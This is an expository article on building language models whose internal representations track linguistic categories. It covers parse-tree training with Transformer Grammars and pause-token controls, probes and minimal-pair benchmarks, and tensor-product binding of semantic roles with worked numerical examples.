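# Linguistically grounded model design: building language models whose internal representations reflect linguistic categories

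## Linguistic categories, inferential categories and representations

Linguistically grounded model design means building language models whose internal states follow categories that linguists and logicians already use. A language model computes long lists of numbers to assign probabilities to the next piece of a text, and ordinary training doesn't specify how those numbers are organised. Researchers in this field pick a category, such as noun phrase, agent or substitution, and set up the model or its training so that the category has a known place among the numbers. They hope this will make the model easier for people to interpret and steer.

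Linguistic grounding is different from symbol grounding, in which a word is grounded when it connects to the thing it names. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) concerns the link between tokens of language and tokens that stand for an environment, and *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) assumes that understanding language requires representations of the world. Linguistic grounding involves no such link, so a model could classify "oxygen" as a noun and give it the role of the thing required from sentences alone.

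### One sentence, several analyses

A linguistic category is a class that a theory of language assigns to words, phrases or relations. Theories differ in what they classify, so the same sentence falls under several sets of categories. Zhang's (2026) Manchester doctoral thesis, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, uses the example "animals require oxygen for survival".

| Word | Part of speech | Dependency | Semantic role |
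|---|---|---|---|
| animals | noun | subject of "require" | ARG0, the one that requires |
| require | verb | root of the sentence | PRED, the predicate |
| oxygen | noun | object of "require" | ARG1, the thing required |
| for | adposition | marker attached to "survival" | ARGM-PRP, purpose (with "survival") |
| survival | noun | modifier of "require" | ARGM-PRP, purpose (with "for") |

Parts of speech sort single words. Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme meant to work across languages, has 17 of these tags. A constituency analysis groups words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, which gives a tree that fits on one line:

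[S [NP animals] [VP require [NP oxygen] [PP for [NP survival]]]]

Here S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and PP for prepositional phrase. One way to check a bracketing like this is to move a phrase. "For survival" can move to the front without "oxygen" ("for survival, animals require oxygen"), which is a reason to attach it inside the verb phrase and not to the noun. A dependency analysis links each word to the one word it depends on and names the link, without grouping words into phrases.

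Semantic roles describe the part each phrase plays in the event or state that the verb expresses. Zhang glosses ARG0 as the agent, or doer of the action, although requiring oxygen is not really an action. The numbered labels come from PropBank, a corpus of annotated verbs, where ARG0 marks the most agent-like participant. A phrase keeps its role when its grammatical function changes. In "oxygen is required by animals for survival", the subject is "oxygen", but "animals" is still ARG0.

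Logicians compress the sentence further. In *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025), a survey of the field, Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas write it as λx(animals(x) → require(x, oxygen)), which means that if x is an animal, x requires oxygen. The formula omits the purpose phrase. Each analysis keeps some distinctions and drops others, and researchers disagree about which analysis a model should follow.

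An inferential category is a class of step from premises to conclusion. Zhang's thesis supplies a second premise, that a bird is a kind of animal. From the two premises, a reader can conclude that birds require oxygen for survival. The step replaces "animals", the phrase in ARG0 position, with "birds" and leaves the rest unchanged. This inference type is called argument substitution. *Guiding Natural Language Inference through Lexical Inference Types* (Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) defines it on graphs of meaning, whose nodes are concepts and whose labelled edges are roles. The step replaces part of one premise's graph with part of the other's. In EntailmentBank, a collection of science explanations broken into small inferences, the original annotators classed 42% of the training steps as some kind of substitution, a figure that *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations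 in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) reproduces.

The same two premises also support "both animals and birds require oxygen for survival", which joins two arguments and substitutes nothing. The premises alone therefore do not determine which conclusion a model should produce. A type label narrows the choice but does not guarantee that the conclusion is true. For example, the same substitution turns "birds can fly" and "a penguin is a kind of bird" into the false conclusion "penguins can fly". Zhang distinguishes formal inference, which is valid because of its form whatever the terms mean, from material inference, which depends on what the terms mean and can fail when the content changes. Inferences from everyday generalisations about birds are material, even when they look like syllogisms.

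### From tokens to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Models look up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token, then pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each layer and position is called a hidden state. In Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

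Nearly all current language models are Transformers, and a Transformer layer adds to the hidden state where older networks replaced it. Following the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the state at layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention term brings in information from other positions. It scores each earlier token for relevance to the current one, turns the scores into weights, and adds a weighted mixture of vectors computed from those tokens. At "require", a high weight on "animals" can carry over the fact that the subject is plural. The feed-forward term then transforms each position by itself. After the last layer, L, the model rescales the state, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores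 into probabilities for the next token:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

LN is the rescaling, W_U is the matrix, and softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities (positive numbers that sum to one). Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. It uses no labels for nouns or agents.

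*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that because each layer adds to a token's vector, the final state is the initial vector plus the sum of all the layers' contributions, and an early layer's contribution can survive to the end. Researchers can intervene by adding their own vector halfway through the layers, in the same way a layer does, and observing how the output changes.

Some designs in this field use an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a whole sentence into a single short vector, and its decoder rebuilds the sentence from that vector. The space of these vectors is the autoencoder's latent space. For other models, "latent space" means the space of hidden states.

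### Minimal pairs

Researchers can test a language model's grammar using only its output probabilities. They compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences of a minimal pair. These sentences differ in one grammatical respect, and usually one is acceptable and the other is not, as in "animals require oxygen" and "animals requires oxygen". A harder pair, from the literature that Millière reviews, is "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". The verb must agree with "keys", but the nearest noun before it is the singular "cabinet", so a model that matched each verb to the noun before it would wrongly prefer "is".

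Some test builders also replace all the content words with random words of the same grammatical form, as in Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so that familiarity with the subject matter does not help. Most compare probabilities rather than asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical, since the answer would also depend on whether the model has learned what "grammatical" means.

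BLiMP, a widely used English benchmark, has 67 types of minimal pair with 1,000 pairs each. Random guessing scores 50%, and individual people agree with the benchmark's labels about 88.6% of the time. A good score describes a model's behaviour but does not show whether anything inside the model corresponds to "subject" or "plural".

### Directions and regions

The correspondence meant here is geometric. A hidden state with 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a category can correspond to a direction in that space, with states lying further along it when the category applies more strongly. The classic examples come from Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gave each word one fixed vector. As Millière recounts, the step from "walk" to "walked" is parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam", so one direction represents the past tense. The linear representation hypothesis is the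 conjecture that models represent high-level concepts in this way.

A category can also correspond to a region. The simplest region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which consists of all states h for which w·h > b, where w is a fixed vector and b is a threshold. Zhang's thesis uses convex cones, which fan out from the origin. If two vectors lie in such a cone, so does any sum of positive multiples of them. "Animals as ARG0" has one cone and "oxygen as ARG1" has another.

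### Encoded, separated, used

Researchers often conflate three claims about a model and a category. The first is that the model encodes the category, meaning that the category can be recovered from the hidden states. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the category from those states. The second is that the model separates categories into distinct regions, directions or components, so that one can change while the others stay the same. The third is that the model uses the category, meaning that changing it inside the model changes the output in the way expected for that category.

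A toy model with two numbers per hidden state shows how far apart the claims are. Suppose that its training texts contain only sentences like "animals need seeds" and "a bird needs oxygen", in which the agent is always a living creature and the patient, the thing acted on or needed, never is. The states at the four nouns are:

| Noun | Role | Animate? | Number | Hidden state (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
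| animals | agent | yes | plural | (1, 1) |
| bird | agent | yes | singular | (1, −1) |
| seeds | patient | no | plural | (−1, 1) |
| oxygen | patient | no | singular | (−1, −1) |

Let the probability that the next word is "need" be 1/(1 + e^(−4y)), which is 0.98 when y is 1 and 0.02 when y is −1.

Role is encoded, since a probe can identify it correctly every time from the sign of x. But it is not separated from animacy, because both lie along x. Moving "animals" from x = 1 to x = −1 changes it from agent to patient and also from animate to inanimate, and the plane has no position for "birds" in "lions eat birds", which is an animate patient. The model also does not use role. In these texts a patient comes after its verb, so a model that relied on role should no longer predict "need" once "animals" has become a patient. The formula does not contain x, however, so the probability stays at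 0.98. This is a bad model, since it also predicts a verb after "seeds". Number is encoded, separated and used, because it is the only category on the y axis and flipping y changes the verb form the model predicts.

Philosophers have drawn part of this distinction. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that part of a model represents a property. The pattern of activations must carry information about the property ("encoded"), the system must use that information for its task ("used"), and misrepresentation must be possible. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third requirement. Harding's criteria reasonably leave out separation, since a model could represent two properties without separating them. Separation matters here because designers want to change one property at a time.

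Even with statistical measures of information, the third claim does not follow from the first. If agents and patients are equally common in the toy texts, x carries one bit of information about role, the most that any variable can carry about a two-way category, yet the output does not depend on x. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues more generally that a system can share a great deal of information with a variable and still have no state that works as a representation of it.

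*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) looks for parts of speech in Llama-3-8B's hidden states using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a much longer vector in which nearly all entries are zero. The non-zero entries are supposed to be easier to interpret. A probe on these entries predicted the part of speech with 88% accuracy, so they encode the category, but they separate the parts of speech only partly. For each tag, Bondielli and colleagues selected a small group of entries that covers nearly all its words, then counted how often the group was also active on words with other tags. The groups' average selectivity score was 0.27, where 1 means that a group responds only to its own tag and 0.06 is chance. Entries chosen for adjectives, for example, were often active on nouns. Bondielli and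 colleagues note that they did not test whether the model uses these groups.

### Where a category can enter

Linguistically grounded design deliberately separates linguistic categories in a model's representations and, if possible, makes the model use that separation. Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas propose that distinct semantic roles or categories should have separable regions or distinct axes in the latent space. According to Zhang's thesis, ordinary models spread features such as "animal as subject" and "oxygen as object" over many numbers and mix them together, so changing the animal to a bird may disturb other parts of the meaning. If each category had its own region or axis, the substitution a reader makes on paper could be made by an operation on the vector.

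A designer can introduce the category at four places, the first of which is the training text. The designer can add the brackets of a parse tree to a sentence as extra symbols, or put the words "argument substitution" before a pair of premises. Sometimes better-chosen sentences can partly teach the category without any labels. Adding "lions eat birds" to the toy corpus would mean that living creatures no longer appear only as agents, so training would favor a model that distinguishes the two.

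The loss is another. This is the number that training drives down, normally the prediction error alone, and a designer can add a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{category}}$$

The second term might be the error of a small classifier that predicts each phrase's role from the latent vector. The weight λ sets how much prediction accuracy the designer will risk to make the latent vector reflect the category. Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary model.

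The category can also shape the architecture, which determines what the model can compute and in what order. For example, a designer could restrict attention so that "for" and "survival" must merge into a phrase before any later word can use them. Zhang's thesis includes a model with two encoders, one for the parse tree and one for the words. In the toy model, the corresponding change would be to add a third dimension to each state, since two dimensions cannot give role, animacy and grammatical number independent directions.

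Finally, the designer can reserve a coordinate or block of the vector and label it as carrying a particular category, such as ARG0. The location assigned to the category is then known before training starts, whereas a tree-shaped architecture may still spread "noun phrase" across all 4,096 numbers. However, training may encode something else in the labelled component. Many designs combine two or more of these approaches, which makes it harder to tell which of them produced the results.

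Models trained only to predict text already encode a good deal of syntax, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that researchers also recovered semantic roles from early models such as ELMo and BERT, which were not designed to represent them. Showing that a probe can find agents in a new model therefore shows little about the new design. A more informative test compares the model with the same model trained on the same text without the built-in categories. It measures how cleanly each model separates the categories, whether changing a category's representation changes the output accordingly, and how much prediction accuracy the new design loses.

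## Building parse trees into the model

The most direct way to give a language model a parse tree is to write the tree into its training text. A syntactic language model generates a sentence together with its parse tree by ordinary next-token prediction. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the format with the sentence "Cats chase mice".

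### Writing the tree as text

The plain sentence has three tokens. With its tree it has seven:

(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)

"(S" opens the sentence and "(VP" opens the verb phrase. Each closing bracket repeats the label of the phrase it ends, and each labelled bracket is a token in the model's vocabulary. (This tree leaves one-word noun phrases such as "Cats" unbracketed.) Researchers call the conversion linearisation, since it turns a tree into a line. A second version doubles every closing bracket, for reasons that come up below, and has nine tokens:

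(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) VP) S) S)

Let x be the sentence, y its tree and z₁ to z_T the linearised sequence. The model's probability for the sentence and tree together is the product of its predictions along the sequence:

$$p(x,y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

For the seven-token version, the first three factors are the probabilities of "(S" at the start, "Cats" after "(S", and "(VP" after "(S Cats". When the model predicts "chase", the preceding "(VP" already makes most of the vocabulary unlikely.

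The probability of the sentence by itself is the sum over all its possible trees:

$$p(x)=\sum_{y}p(x,y)$$

"I saw the man with the telescope" has one tree in which the man has the telescope and another in which the speaker looks through it. If the model gives these trees probabilities of 0.000006 and 0.000002, the sentence's probability is at least their sum, 0.000008. The exact probability can't be computed because the number of possible bracketings is infinite. Researchers therefore use a separate parser to propose plausible trees, usually 300, and add up only their probabilities. The result is a lower bound, so tree models may predict text somewhat better than their published figures suggest.

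Both sequences above are depth-first: each phrase is finished before the next one starts. A breadth-first order would generate the upper levels of the tree before most of the words. *Does Traversal Order Matter?* (2026) compares the two and reports that the depth-first order does better on tests focused on syntax.

In 2016, before researchers applied this approach to Transformers, Dyer and colleagues introduced recurrent neural network grammars. These models generated bracketed sequences with a recurrent network, which processes symbols one after another, and merged each phrase into a single vector after generating its closing bracket. They did well on small corpora but were slow to train, and researchers found them hard to scale.

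### Composing a phrase into one vector

Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, brought the merging step to Transformers by changing which positions can attend to which. Normally each token can attend to every earlier token. A Transformer Grammar keeps a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at its end, and most tokens can attend only to what is on the stack. When a phrase closes, its parts leave the stack and one vector for the whole phrase replaces them. An attention mask, a table of permitted pairs of positions, enforces the rule. For "Cats chase mice" the mask works out as follows, with subscripts for the two copies of each closing bracket:

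| Step | Symbol | Earlier positions it can attend to | Predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (S | none | Cats |
| 2 | Cats | (S | (VP |
| 3 | (VP | (S, Cats | chase |
| 4 | chase | (S, Cats, (VP | mice |
| 5 | mice | (S, Cats, (VP, chase | VP) |
| 6 | VP)₁ | (VP, chase, mice | nothing |
| 7 | VP)₂ | (S, Cats, VP)₁ | S) |
| 8 | S)₁ | (S, Cats, VP)₁ | nothing |
| 9 | S)₂ | S)₁ | nothing (end of sentence) |

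Closing brackets come in pairs because each has two functions and each position performs only one attention operation. The first copy composes the phrase. At step 6, "VP)₁" can attend only to the contents of its verb phrase, so its hidden state becomes a summary of them. The second copy attends to the stack, where that summary replaces "chase" and "mice", and predicts the next symbol. No position after step 6 can attend to "chase" or "mice" directly.

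The effect is clearer when a long phrase comes first. In "the blue bird sings", the noun phrase has closed before the model predicts the verb. For the verb to agree with "bird", the vector for the noun phrase has to encode that the phrase is singular.

With this mask, a designer knows before training that information about a finished phrase will be in the state at its first closing bracket, and that whatever the phrase contributes to later predictions must pass through that state. Brackets in the text alone do not guarantee this. As with any tree-shaped architecture, though, the mask does not determine how the information is arranged in the vector.

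The vector may also contain information from outside its phrase. "Chase" can attend to "Cats" while the verb phrase is open, so the verb phrase's vector can contain traces of the subject. Sartran and colleagues argue that training discourages this, because later positions have a more direct route to the outside material. Nesting also limits how far information travels. The sentence's vector draws on the verb phrase's vector from the layer below, so a word that sits d phrases deep needs at least d layers to affect the topmost vector.

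### What the brackets and the mask each contribute

Sartran and colleagues trained three kinds of model with 252 million parameters on about 40 million words of news: one on plain text, one on bracketed text with ordinary attention, and one on bracketed text with the mask. They trained each kind 100 times from different random starting points. They tested the models on syntactic generalization (SG) tests, also available through SyntaxGym, which check whether a model assigns lower probability to particular words where grammar predicts it should. The plain model averaged 69.5, the bracketed model 80.2 and the masked model 82.5. The brackets therefore account for most of the 13-point gain, and the mask adds 2.3 points.

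The trees also have to be correct. When Sartran and colleagues retrained the masked model on trees with the same words but systematically wrong structure, its SG scores fell to between 52 and 57, well below those of the model with no trees.

The mask made prediction worse. Perplexity, the usual measure, is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that actually occur. The plain, bracketed and masked models had perplexities of 31.2, 29.8 and 30.3 on single sentences, and 23.1, 22.1 and 26.3 on whole documents. A document model with the mask can access earlier sentences only through their composed vectors, which preserve exact words poorly. The masked model's average log probability was 0.55 lower than the bracketed model's on rare words, but only 0.05 lower on common ones. It also did especially badly on words that the bracketed model could copy from an earlier sentence.

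Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, separated composing a phrase from hiding its parts afterwards. They built 16 models from four two-way choices:

- whether every phrase has exactly two parts
- whether the sequence includes opening brackets
- whether the Transformer itself or a small extra network composes the phrase
- whether the parts stay visible once the phrase is complete

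Leaving the parts visible lowered perplexity in all eight matched pairs, but hiding them raised the SG score by 0.7 to 2.3 points in the four pairs with two-part phrases. The other design choices affected the SG score far more, with results ranging from 40.8 to 82.4, compared with 64.1 for plain text. The four models that combined larger phrases with an extra network all scored below plain text, so a poorly designed composition step can make a model worse at grammar.

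All of these models use constituency trees. *Dependency Transformer Grammars* (2024) uses dependency trees instead, and reports better prediction and syntactic generalization than constituency-based models.

### Trees without brackets

Bracketed text makes sequences two or three times longer, and a model that writes its own trees needs extra steps to produce them whenever it generates text. Several designs avoid both problems by using the tree only to shape hidden states or attention.

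Nandi, Manning and Murty (2024), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, put the tree in the loss, as a weighted penalty added to the prediction error. The penalty pushes selected attention heads towards making the representation of each constituent orthogonal to its context. Two vectors are orthogonal when neither has a component in the direction of the other. If c is a phrase's vector and k is a vector from its context, the part of c that is independent of k is

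$$c_\perp=c-\frac{c\cdot k}{k\cdot k}\,k$$

With c = (3, 1) and k = (1, 0), the part of c perpendicular to k is (0, 1), so most of c lies along the direction of the context. With c = (0, 1), none of it does. A penalty that favours the second case at the boundaries of real phrases pushes the hidden states for "chase mice" away from the direction of those for "Cats". The model can still incur some penalty where that improves its predictions. Because the loss is used only during training, the finished model takes ordinary text and runs as an ordinary Transformer.

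*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) uses a different penalty, on attention weights, in a model that fills in hidden words from the context on both sides:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

D(x_i) is the set of words that depend on word x_i. The score γ for a pair of words is the largest attention weight from the first to the second in any head or layer, plus the largest in the other direction. In "Cats chase mice", both nouns depend on "chase". If the largest weight from "chase" to "Cats" is 0.7 and the largest from "Cats" to "chase" is 0.5, the pair scores 1.2. With λ = −0.1, the pair lowers the loss by 0.12, so training encourages attention between grammatically related words, whereas a positive λ discourages it. Reversing the sign is useful for research because it produces two models with the same architecture and training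 text that differ in whether training favoured or opposed the syntactic pattern.

In *Tree-Planted Transformers*, Yoshida, Someya and Oseki also work on attention, which they train to follow distances in a parse tree. The distance between two words is the number of links that separate them. In "the dog near the cats barks", "cats" is next to "barks" in the sentence, but "dog" is closer in the tree, with a single link to the verb. A model that attends by tree distance should therefore give "dog" more weight when it processes the verb.

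Pushdown Layers (Murty et al., 2023) track part of the state of a stack. According to Wang and colleagues, the language model trains together with a small parser that decides which earlier material each new word attaches to. These decisions give each word a depth, and the depths bias attention. When Wang and colleagues reimplemented Pushdown Layers at 100 million parameters, the model scored 74.86 on SG and 76.76 on BLiMP, the benchmark of minimal pairs. A model trained on plain text scored 69.80 and 70.77, and one trained on text with the brackets written in scored 81.40 and 80.95.

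Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) asked in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* whether such a bias helps with constructions that children master from very little evidence. Their benchmark, PoSH-Bench, has minimal pairs such as "Can the man the boy did see explain?" and "Did the man the boy see can explain?". The second sentence is wrong because it moves the first auxiliary to the front instead of the main clause's auxiliary. Yang and colleagues trained small models on 10 million words, a low estimate of what a child has heard by age five. The Tree-Planted Transformer did best on BLiMP and two other broad grammar tests, but its advantage on PoSH-Bench was much smaller and less consistent. The model did better on questions like these and on what "herself" can refer to, but not on islands, the phrases from which a question word cannot move.

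Even the broad result needs some caution, because the tree-planted model trained on separate sentences, like those in the grammar tests, whereas the models with the other biases that Yang and colleagues tried trained on longer chunks of text. Yang and colleagues also gave PoSH-Bench to GPT-5.4, a large commercial model from OpenAI, to check the questions, and it scored above 90% in all nine subcategories.

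### Models that find their own trees

Other models are given no parse trees and construct them while learning to predict text. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) compared three of these models.

StructFormer contains a small network that estimates how far apart neighbouring words are in the tree and how high each word stands. It uses these estimates to compute the probability that each word depends on every other word, then uses the probabilities to limit attention. If "chase" comes out highest in "Cats chase mice", the two nouns will probably depend on it. UDGN does much the same with a recurrent parser. GPST works with phrases instead of word-to-word dependencies. Its autoencoder finds a tree by joining neighbouring stretches of text two at a time, and a Transformer then learns to produce the sentence by either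 generating a word or composing the top two items on the stack. For "Cats chase mice", it would generate the three words, compose "chase" with "mice", and then compose "Cats" with the result.

Arps and colleagues trained each design three times on the same 85 million words of English, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. Runs of the same design produced different trees. For example, GPST's trees scored 16.4, 29.9 and 39.8 in the three runs for similarity to a trivial tree in which each new word joins everything before it. This is a serious problem for a designer who wants to know where a category is, because the phrase that holds "chase mice" in one run may not exist in the next. Induced phrases also have no labels, so someone would have to work out afterwards which ones are verb phrases.

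The trees did not improve performance on English grammar overall either. An ordinary Transformer scored 76.3 on BLiMP, StructFormer 73.5, GPST 72.4 and UDGN 69.8. GPST beat the Transformer on four of the twelve types of phenomenon and tied with it on a fifth. It also did clearly better on artificial languages of nested brackets, especially when the two halves of a pair were far apart and the strings were longer than any in training. These languages have exactly the structure GPST assumes, without the ambiguity of English.

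### Scaling to a billion parameters

Most of this evidence comes from small models, and it leaves open whether brackets help because they describe phrases or because they add tokens. Every extra token gives a Transformer another position to compute something before the next word. Wang and colleagues tested this with pause tokens, which carry no information. They put one pause after every word in one version of the text and two in another, making the text two and three times as long. Single closing brackets make it about 2.4 times as long, and doubled closing brackets about 3.2 times.

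They compared 12 configurations, one with plain text and 11 with brackets. Two of the 11 use ordinary attention, one with single closing brackets and the other with doubled ones. Four more change the brackets by tripling the closing ones, dropping the opening ones, merging adjacent closing ones, or shuffling all of them among the words. The remaining five restrict attention. One uses the full mask from Transformer Grammars, two compose a phrase but leave its words visible, and two apply different masks to different heads.

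Wang and colleagues trained all 12 at 100 million parameters and eight of them at 500 million, both times on BBC News. They then trained the two bracketed versions with ordinary attention at one billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages with about 100 billion tokens. The last column of the table gives average accuracy on 11 tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge.

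| Training text | BLiMP, 100M | SG, 100M | BLiMP, 500M | SG, 500M | BLiMP, 1B | SG, 1B | 11 tasks, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70.77 | 69.80 | 72.31 | 80.88 | 79.65 | 88.01 | 53.20 |
| Brackets, single closing | 80.95 | 81.40 | 82.76 | 83.43 | 81.79 | 89.95 | 53.56 |
| Brackets, doubled closing | 81.46 | 79.47 | 83.72 | 80.68 | 80.98 | 89.00 | 55.88 |
| One pause per word | 70.85 | 75.11 | 70.85 | 79.00 | 80.83 | 86.54 | 55.17 |
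| Two pauses per word | 72.59 | 76.97 | 72.69 | 78.18 | 80.36 | 86.59 | 55.80 |

On the 11 tasks, the best tree model scores 2.68 points higher than the plain-text model and 0.08 higher than the two-pause model. It clearly beats the two-pause model only on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and clearly loses only on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most likely continuation of a description. Without BoolQ, the two-pause model would lead by 55.04 to 54.71. So at this size, syntax isn't needed to explain the gain in general ability, since meaningless tokens produce nearly the same gain.

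The tree models did better on grammar, however. At one billion parameters, both scored at least 2.4 points higher than either pause model on SG. Their margins on BLiMP were smaller, and the model with doubled brackets was only 0.15 points ahead of the model with one pause. At 500 million parameters, the tree models led their matching pause models on BLiMP by more than 11 points.

These results don't establish that scale makes brackets unnecessary, because the training corpus changed along with model size. The 100-million-parameter models trained on an older BBC collection full of repeated articles. The 500-million-parameter models trained on a different corpus of about 0.8 billion tokens, and the billion-parameter models on roughly 125 times as much text, from another source and with a different tokenizer. Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons across these settings cannot isolate the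 effect of size. Between 500 million and one billion parameters, the plain-text model gained 7.3 points on BLiMP while both tree models lost a little. This fits the idea that a plain model can learn from enough text what the brackets would have supplied, but it doesn't establish whether the additional text or the additional parameters caused the gain.

The remaining grammar gaps at one billion parameters were also measured using a single trained model for each row. When Sartran and colleagues trained the same designs 100 times, SG scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6 to 2.1 points. That is similar to the 1.94-point lead of single brackets over plain text at one billion parameters. Larger models may vary less, but nobody has repeated these runs to check.

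The smaller models allow a clean comparison for the attention mask, because the full mask and the doubled brackets use the same text. The masked models scored 1.8 points higher on BLiMP at 100 million parameters and 0.4 lower at 500 million. At both sizes, they did slightly worse on SG and about three points worse on news summaries. Wang and colleagues did not train masked models at one billion parameters. Ordinary attention also runs on the fast standard code for graphics processors, so they had practical reasons to drop the mask.

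### Where the test-time trees come from

A tree model needs parse trees during testing, and the appendix to *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study* describes a different source of trees for each kind of test.

For BLiMP, a separate parser called Benepar proposes 300 trees for each sentence of a pair, and the tree model's score is the sum of its probabilities for the sentence with each tree. Plain and pause models score the sentence without a tree. For SG, the tree model builds its own trees from left to right, keeping the 300 most probable partial trees at each word. For the 11 tasks, Benepar provides one tree for each piece of the prompt and each possible answer, and the score counts only the probabilities of the answer's words.

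This matters most for BLiMP. The tree model scores only the trees that the parser proposes. If those trees fit acceptable sentences better than unacceptable ones, some of the model's preference for acceptable sentences comes from the parser. The results give some reason to suspect this. At 500 million parameters, the two tree models score 10.5 and 11.4 points higher than the plain-text model on BLiMP, where they have help from a parser. On SG, where they have no such help, one scores 2.6 points higher and the other 0.2 points lower. In an earlier set of runs at the same size, on the BBC collection with repeated articles, the model with single brackets scored 11 points higher than the plain-text model on BLiMP and 8 points lower on SG.

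However, at 100 million parameters the same design led by 11.6 points on SG without any supplied trees, and the two benchmarks cover different constructions. So far, the BLiMP gaps measure the combined effect of the model and the parser. Scoring BLiMP with trees that the model produces itself would show how much the parser contributes.

On the 11 tasks, the supplied tree can reveal information about upcoming words. The parser processes the whole answer before placing the first bracket, so "(VP" before "chase" shows that a verb phrase starts there, but the score excludes the probability of the bracket itself. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of this exclusion on eight tasks, using raw probabilities. It raised the average score by 2.16 points for single brackets and 0.62 for doubled ones, though the second gain could be due to chance. Both gains are much larger than the 0.08-point difference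 between doubled brackets and two pauses.

### What a closing bracket stores

BLiMP, SG and the 11 tasks all measure behaviour, so none of them shows whether a model stores phrases in any particular place.

Wang and colleagues offer three explanations for why brackets help even with ordinary attention. Predicting brackets may teach the model where phrases begin and end. The brackets may also provide extra computation at phrase boundaries, where it is most useful. Finally, closing brackets may serve as summary points, so that the state at "VP)" holds a compressed version of "chase mice". This last explanation matters most for linguistic grounding, because it would give each phrase a known location without a mask. Wang and colleagues did not test it, and they write that a test would require interventions on the model's internal representations or attention patterns.

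To test whether a model summarises a verb phrase at its closing bracket, one could replace the state at "VP)" with the state from another sentence's verb phrase and check whether later predictions change to match the new phrase. A probe at the bracket would not show this, because the token there is literally "VP)" and a classifier could recover "verb phrase" from the token's own vector, even if the model had summarised nothing. In a Transformer Grammar, later positions can get information about a finished verb phrase only through that state. With ordinary attention, they can attend directly to "chase" and "mice" and ignore the bracket. The models that Wang and colleagues scaled up use ordinary attention, so although they produce better summaries and train faster, they need not represent a phrase at its closing bracket.

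## Semantic roles as regions of a latent space

A parse tree shows which words of a sentence belong together, but not the semantic role each participant plays. To turn "animals require oxygen" into "birds require oxygen" by editing a vector, a designer needs to change what fills the ARG0 role (the most agent-like participant) without changing ARG1 (the thing required). A plain sum of word vectors can't support this edit, because "animals require oxygen" and "oxygen requires animals" would have the same sum.

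### Binding fillers to roles

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out a solution in papers of 1987 and 1990. Each role, such as ARG0, has a vector, and so does each filler, such as "animals". Multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a grid of numbers, the tensor product, which binds the filler to the role. The sentence is the sum of these grids. In the notation of Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*,

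$$E=\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i=\sum_i f_i r_i^\top$$

where f_i is a filler's vector and r_i is the vector of its role.

Two-dimensional vectors are enough for the two arguments of "require". Let "animals" be (1, 2), "oxygen" (3, 1), ARG0 (1, 0) and ARG1 (1, 1). With "animals" as ARG0 and "oxygen" as ARG1, the sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

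Swapping the arguments gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column is (4, 3) both times, the sum of the two word vectors. The second column differs depending on who requires what.

Multiplying the grid by a role's unbinding vector recovers that role's filler. The unbinding vector has a dot product of 1 with its own role's vector and 0 with every other role's vector. It is (1, −1) for ARG0 and (0, 1) for ARG1. In the first grid, (1, −1) gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is "animals", and (0, 1) gives (3, 1), which is "oxygen". In the second grid, the same vectors give "oxygen" as ARG0 and "animals" as ARG1.

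We can then replace "animals" with "birds" by addition. If "birds" is (2, 2), subtracting "animals" from it gives (1, 0), and binding that difference to ARG0 gives a grid with 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Adding this grid to the first one changes the 4 to a 5. Unbinding ARG0 now gives (2, 2), which is "birds", and unbinding ARG1 still gives "oxygen".

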